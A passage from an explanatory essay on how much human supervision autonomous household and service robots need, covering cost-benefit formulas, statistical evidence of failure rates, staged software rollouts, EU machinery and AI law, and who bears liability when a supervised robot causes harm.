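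Neither helps if the robot doesn't recognise the medicine. If somebody leaves a pill box on a dirty plate, the robot will come across medicine during the chore it does alone. The rule therefore has to apply to the object, whatever the task, and the robot should ask when it can't identify something.

Less human control is sometimes better. Shneiderman classes airbags and pacemakers as high automation with low human control, because nobody has time to intervene, and says that such devices need extensive testing. A robot's protective stop belongs in the same category. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses the same framework but treats that whole category as a problem, citing trading software that acts faster than traders can react. For a moving arm, Shneiderman's view makes more sense, since a stop that waited for approval would come too late. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026)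 adds that too much human control also carries risks. One such risk would be letting an operator switch off the robot's speed limit.

### What a minute of supervision is worth

Whether to supervise part of a task depends on how often the robot fails there, how serious the failure is, whether anyone can undo it, how much time there is to step in, and what share of failures an operator would prevent. Three numbers can cover all five. A failure that people can undo costs less, and a shortage of time lowers the share that the operator prevents. Supervision is then worth

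V = f·C·q

per task, where f is the chance of failure, C the cost of one failure and q the share of failures that the operator would prevent.

Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 tasks, a failure costs $500, and an operator would prevent 70% of failures. Supervision then saves an average of $0.35 per task, which pays for about one minute of an operator's time at $20 an hour. If the task takes ten minutes, supervising all of it costs $3.33, nearly ten times what it saves. Constant supervision would pay for itself only if the robot failed at least once in about 105 tasks.

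The operator therefore has to use that minute where it helps most. The next table applies the formula to parts of one dishwasher load, using invented figures.

| Part of the task | Chance of failure | Cost of a failure | Share prevented | Operator time worth paying for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading plastic bowls | 1 in 50 | $1 | 90% | 3 seconds |
| Loading wine glasses | 1 in 200 | $15 | 30% | 4 seconds |
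| Starting the wash with an antique wooden bowl inside | 1 in 500 | $100 | 90% | 32 seconds |

The best time for a robot to ask for approval is often just before a step that nobody can undo. A robot loading a dishwasher drops plastic bowls most often, but it can pick them up again. A wine glass falls too fast for a remote operator to save, so buying a better gripper would help more than adding supervision. A wooden bowl loaded by mistake can still be taken out until the wash starts, and an operator needs perhaps ten seconds to check a photograph of the racks, so the robot should ask for approval before it starts the wash.

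Sharing an operator changes the sum. If one person looks after ten robots, ten minutes of supervision cost about 33 cents per robot, slightly less than the 35 cents they are worth in the first example. But robots then have to wait for help, which lowers q. If q fell from 70% to 60%, the supervision would be worth only 30 cents and would no longer pay for itself. (The formula leaves out the value of corrections as training data, which could tip the balance the other way.)

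The result is also only as reliable as the estimate of the failure rate. If the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300, supervision could be worth anywhere from 12 cents to $1.17 per task.

### Why injuries need a separate limit

Suppose a robot's arm could break a child's wrist, and an operator could never react in time. Then q is zero and the formula puts the value of supervision at zero, however serious the injury. This is sound advice about whether to pay an operator, but it doesn't make the task acceptable. The company also has to consider the risk that remains with supervision in place:

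f·(1 − q)

In the $500 example, three failures per 10,000 tasks remain. A company might accept that for scratched tables, but it shouldn't for burned children.

The formula also doesn't account for who gains and who suffers. The company saves an operator's wages, while the risk falls on a child who never agreed to it.

Governments put a monetary value on lives when they compare safety rules, and a company can reasonably use such a value to choose between two safeguards. For rare injuries, though, the result depends on the injury rate, which nobody knows. If a company values a serious injury at $10 million and expects one per 10 million tasks, the expected cost is $1 per task. If the true rate could be ten times higher or lower, the expected cost could be anywhere from 10 cents to $10.

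The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, ranks safety measures by priority instead of putting a price on injury. A manufacturer must first eliminate or minimise hazards through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. A company can follow the same order, set a fixed limit for injury, and use the cost formula only for options that meet the limit.

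### How much evidence is enough

A robot that has worked for months without a failure may just have been lucky. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. At the highest failure rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

f = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 independent tasks without a failure, a company can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the record contains one failure, the same claim takes about 4,740 tasks.

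That may be enough for broken plates. To show that the injury rate is below one in a million tasks, a company would need to complete three million tasks without an injury. The fleet of 96 robots that packaged phones would take nearly three months to do that many, working day and night. A cleaning service with 200 visits and no injuries could claim only that fewer than about 1 visit in 67 leads to an injury.

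Companies can verify a low accident rate with fewer trials by testing the parts of an accident separately. Suppose their records show that people step into a moving arm's path in at most one task in 1,000. If the protective stop fails less than once in 1,000 such cases, collisions happen in fewer than one task in a million. Engineers could test the stop with 3,000 staged approaches by a dummy, which is far more practical than running three million chores. This works only if the dummy's approaches resemble real ones, including those of a crouching child, and if the stop is no more likely to fail when people come close. A dark, cluttered hallway could make people more likely to step into the arm's path and the stop more likely to fail.

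A clean record under supervision is weak evidence that a robot can work safely alone, because the operator may have prevented failures. A cautious company would count every takeover as a failure unless a simulation or a replay suggests that the robot would have recovered. This will overcount failures if nervous novices step in too soon, but overcounting is safer than undercounting. Near misses also belong in the record, because they are more common than injuries and can reveal a problem earlier. Shneiderman recommends detailed logs, internal reviews of failures and near misses, and public reports of failures.

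The tasks also have to vary. A robot that loads the same dishwasher 3,000 times has been tested in only one kitchen. If a fault appears only in certain homes, the number of homes matters more than the number of tasks. Testing in 30 homes without seeing the fault supports only the claim that it affects fewer than about one home in ten.

### Updates, new homes and a way back

A software update can make most of this evidence out of date. In the phone-packaging experiment, further training with only four robots made the policy much worse, and a thousand good runs by the old policy would not have revealed this. Strictly speaking, the count starts again with each new version. AgiBot's 16 robots received new policies while they worked, so no version would last long enough to complete 3,000 tasks.

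A company can keep the test evidence for anything the update doesn't affect. If the protective stop runs on separate hardware and doesn't depend on the policy, its tests remain valid as long as the new policy doesn't make the arm move faster or carry heavier loads. The failure detector needs another check even if its code is the same, because its threshold was set using runs of the old policy.

A new home raises a similar problem even if the software hasn't changed. The lighting, furniture and people are different, so earlier results apply only as far as the homes are alike. The operator should watch more closely on the first few visits, however well the robot has done elsewhere. A renovated kitchen or a new baby is also a reason to go back to closer supervision.

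Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. They first test the new policy in simulation and on recordings. Next, they can run it in the background on working robots, where the old policy stays in control while software compares the movements the two policies propose. This reveals large differences, but it can't show what the new movements would have led to. The new policy then controls robots at the company's own sites, then a few customers' robots with an operator watching each one, and finally a growing share of the fleet.

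The early stages reliably catch only common faults. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks on average has a 26% chance of appearing in the first 300. The chance rises to 95% over 3,000 tasks, which would take ten robots 30 days at ten tasks a day each. Developers should write down in advance which results would halt the release, because they may be tempted to explain away a failure after weeks of good results.

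Companies also need to be able to reverse an increase in autonomy. Each robot can keep the previous policy in memory, along with the matching planner and detector thresholds, and switch back to them between chores, when it isn't holding anything. Restoring the old software takes minutes, but returning to closer supervision can take weeks or months if a company has dismissed its operators and must train new ones.

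### The dispute over keeping an operator

Supporters of greater autonomy point out that operators react late, get tired and look into people's homes. A robot that works alone can respond without waiting for the network, and no stranger has to watch people in private spaces such as the bathroom. Intruders can also gain access through the connection that operators use.

These are good reasons to want an autonomous robot, but they assume that it works well enough alone. The gain in privacy is also smaller than claimed, because a robot without an operator still has cameras and its maker may still keep the recordings. Delay matters less for slower mistakes, such as carrying the metal bowl to the microwave.

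The best argument for supervision is that designers can't foresee everything. Shneiderman cites an automatic flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which could act on a single sensor's reading. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people. Pilots would have had a better chance of correcting the system if they had known about it. Shneiderman also quotes a law named after the roboticist Robin Murphy, which holds that robots always fall short of their intended autonomy and that this leaves gaps in how they coordinate with the people who have to solve the problems, as happened with Tau's robot on the reporter's front steps.

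Supporters of autonomy can reply that people are poor at watching for rare events, and an operator who doesn't notice a problem is no use. Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that if people can't do the oversight a policy assigns to them, the policy reduces scrutiny of the software without fixing its faults. Such oversight may be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable.

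A robot's operator has some advantages over the officials in Green's work, who make government decisions using computer-generated risk scores. A dropped plate is obvious at once, whereas an official may never learn that a score was wrong. But Green's objection fully applies to an operator who nominally watches ten robots. If a company assumes that its operators prevent 70% of failures when they prevent only 20%, then in the $500 example eight failures per 10,000 tasks would remain instead of the expected three, and customers would have been falsely reassured.

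The company can run an inexpensive test to help resolve this disagreement. It can stage harmless faults without warning, such as having a robot put a cup in the wrong cupboard, and count how many the operators catch. If they catch 35 out of 50, the share of such faults they would catch in general is probably between 56% and 81%. If they catch only 10, the company has to give them fewer robots, improve the alarms or stop describing the service as supervised.

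### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, spot faults, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't require anyone to approve every action or watch continuously.

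The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It changed how these rules apply and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The Omnibus also moved machinery into a group of products to which Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, concludes that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

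These requirements won't cover all the AI in a robot. The European Union explains in the Omnibus that AI performs a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended only for automation or convenience doesn't count. A model that detects people near the robot's arm would probably qualify, while a policy that folds laundry might not, even though its mistakes could hurt somebody.

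The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027. Several of its requirements bear directly on supervision.

| Requirement | Consequence for a mobile robot |
|---|---|
| The machine performs its safety functions itself, even when it receives remote orders | The protective stop can't depend on the operator |
| An emergency stop is only a backup to other safeguards | A red button doesn't replace separation monitoring |
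| The design avoids monitoring that needs lengthy concentration | Hours of uninterrupted watching are hard to justify |
| A lost connection creates no hazard, and nothing the machine holds may fall | The robot has to keep hold of the pan of oil |
| The machine stays within its defined task and movement space | The maker of a general-purpose robot still has to set limits |
| Safety software can record its decisions, and the data remains available for a year | Authorities can check how the safeguards behaved |

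For mobile machines with an autonomous mode, the European Union distinguishes a supervisor from a driver. A supervisor receives information and alerts from a distance and doesn't have to watch all the time. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see it and its working area. A machine that needs this supervisory function must not operate without it. An operator who takes over a robot to free a stuck plate does more than a supervisor may, so a manufacturer would presumably have to treat the takeover as remote driving.

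The manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover planned software changes and any intended change in the robot's behaviour as it learns. According to the introduction to the European Union's regulation, anyone who later makes an unplanned change must carry out a new assessment if the change adds a hazard or raises a risk and the machine needs significant new protective measures as a result. An outside body must also assess safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The regulation's definitions don't cover that phrase, so it is unclear whether it includes a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

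Home robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances covered by the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, such as a washing machine with Wi-Fi. A humanoid bought to do the laundry might count as a household appliance. A robot that a cleaning company brings to a customer's home seems more likely to count as machinery, because the EU tells manufacturers to allow for inexperienced consumers when a machine provides a service to them. The Omnibus left radio equipment in the group to which Article 14 of the AI Act can apply directly. From August 2028, the Act's oversight rules could therefore apply directly to some home robots, but only through the Machinery Regulation to similar robots in factories.

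### Who answers for a mistake

When a supervised robot hurts somebody, the operator is the easiest person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them, and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. Her term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, summarises her idea, the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

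Software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, but American regulations make the pilots responsible throughout, and courts have upheld that responsibility, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). Pilots at least have long training and a cockpit full of controls, while a household robot's operator may have ten video feeds to watch and a few seconds to react.

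Sometimes the operator may really be at fault. The employee driving the robot that kicked a girl at the museum in Xiangyang had far more control than the people Elish has in mind. But the employee presumably didn't decide to run the robot near a child without a barrier or an effective automatic stop. The Machinery Regulation requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations, so "operator error" would not be a complete defence for a manufacturer in Europe.

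The EU's new Product Liability Directive also makes it harder for manufacturers to shift the blame onto operators. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. If a defect and an operator's mistake both contributed, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. If the robot worked properly and the operator's carelessness was the only cause, national negligence law applies instead, and in many countries employers have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work.

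Paying compensation for an accident is a separate matter from finding its cause. In one case, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The agent made a mistake, but the company had trained the agent, decided what the agent could see, and designed the software that was supposed to reject unsafe advice. To judge the agent fairly, an investigator would need to know what was on the screen, how long the agent had to answer, and how many other cars were waiting. Records of the same details would show whether a robot's operator had a real chance to prevent an injury.
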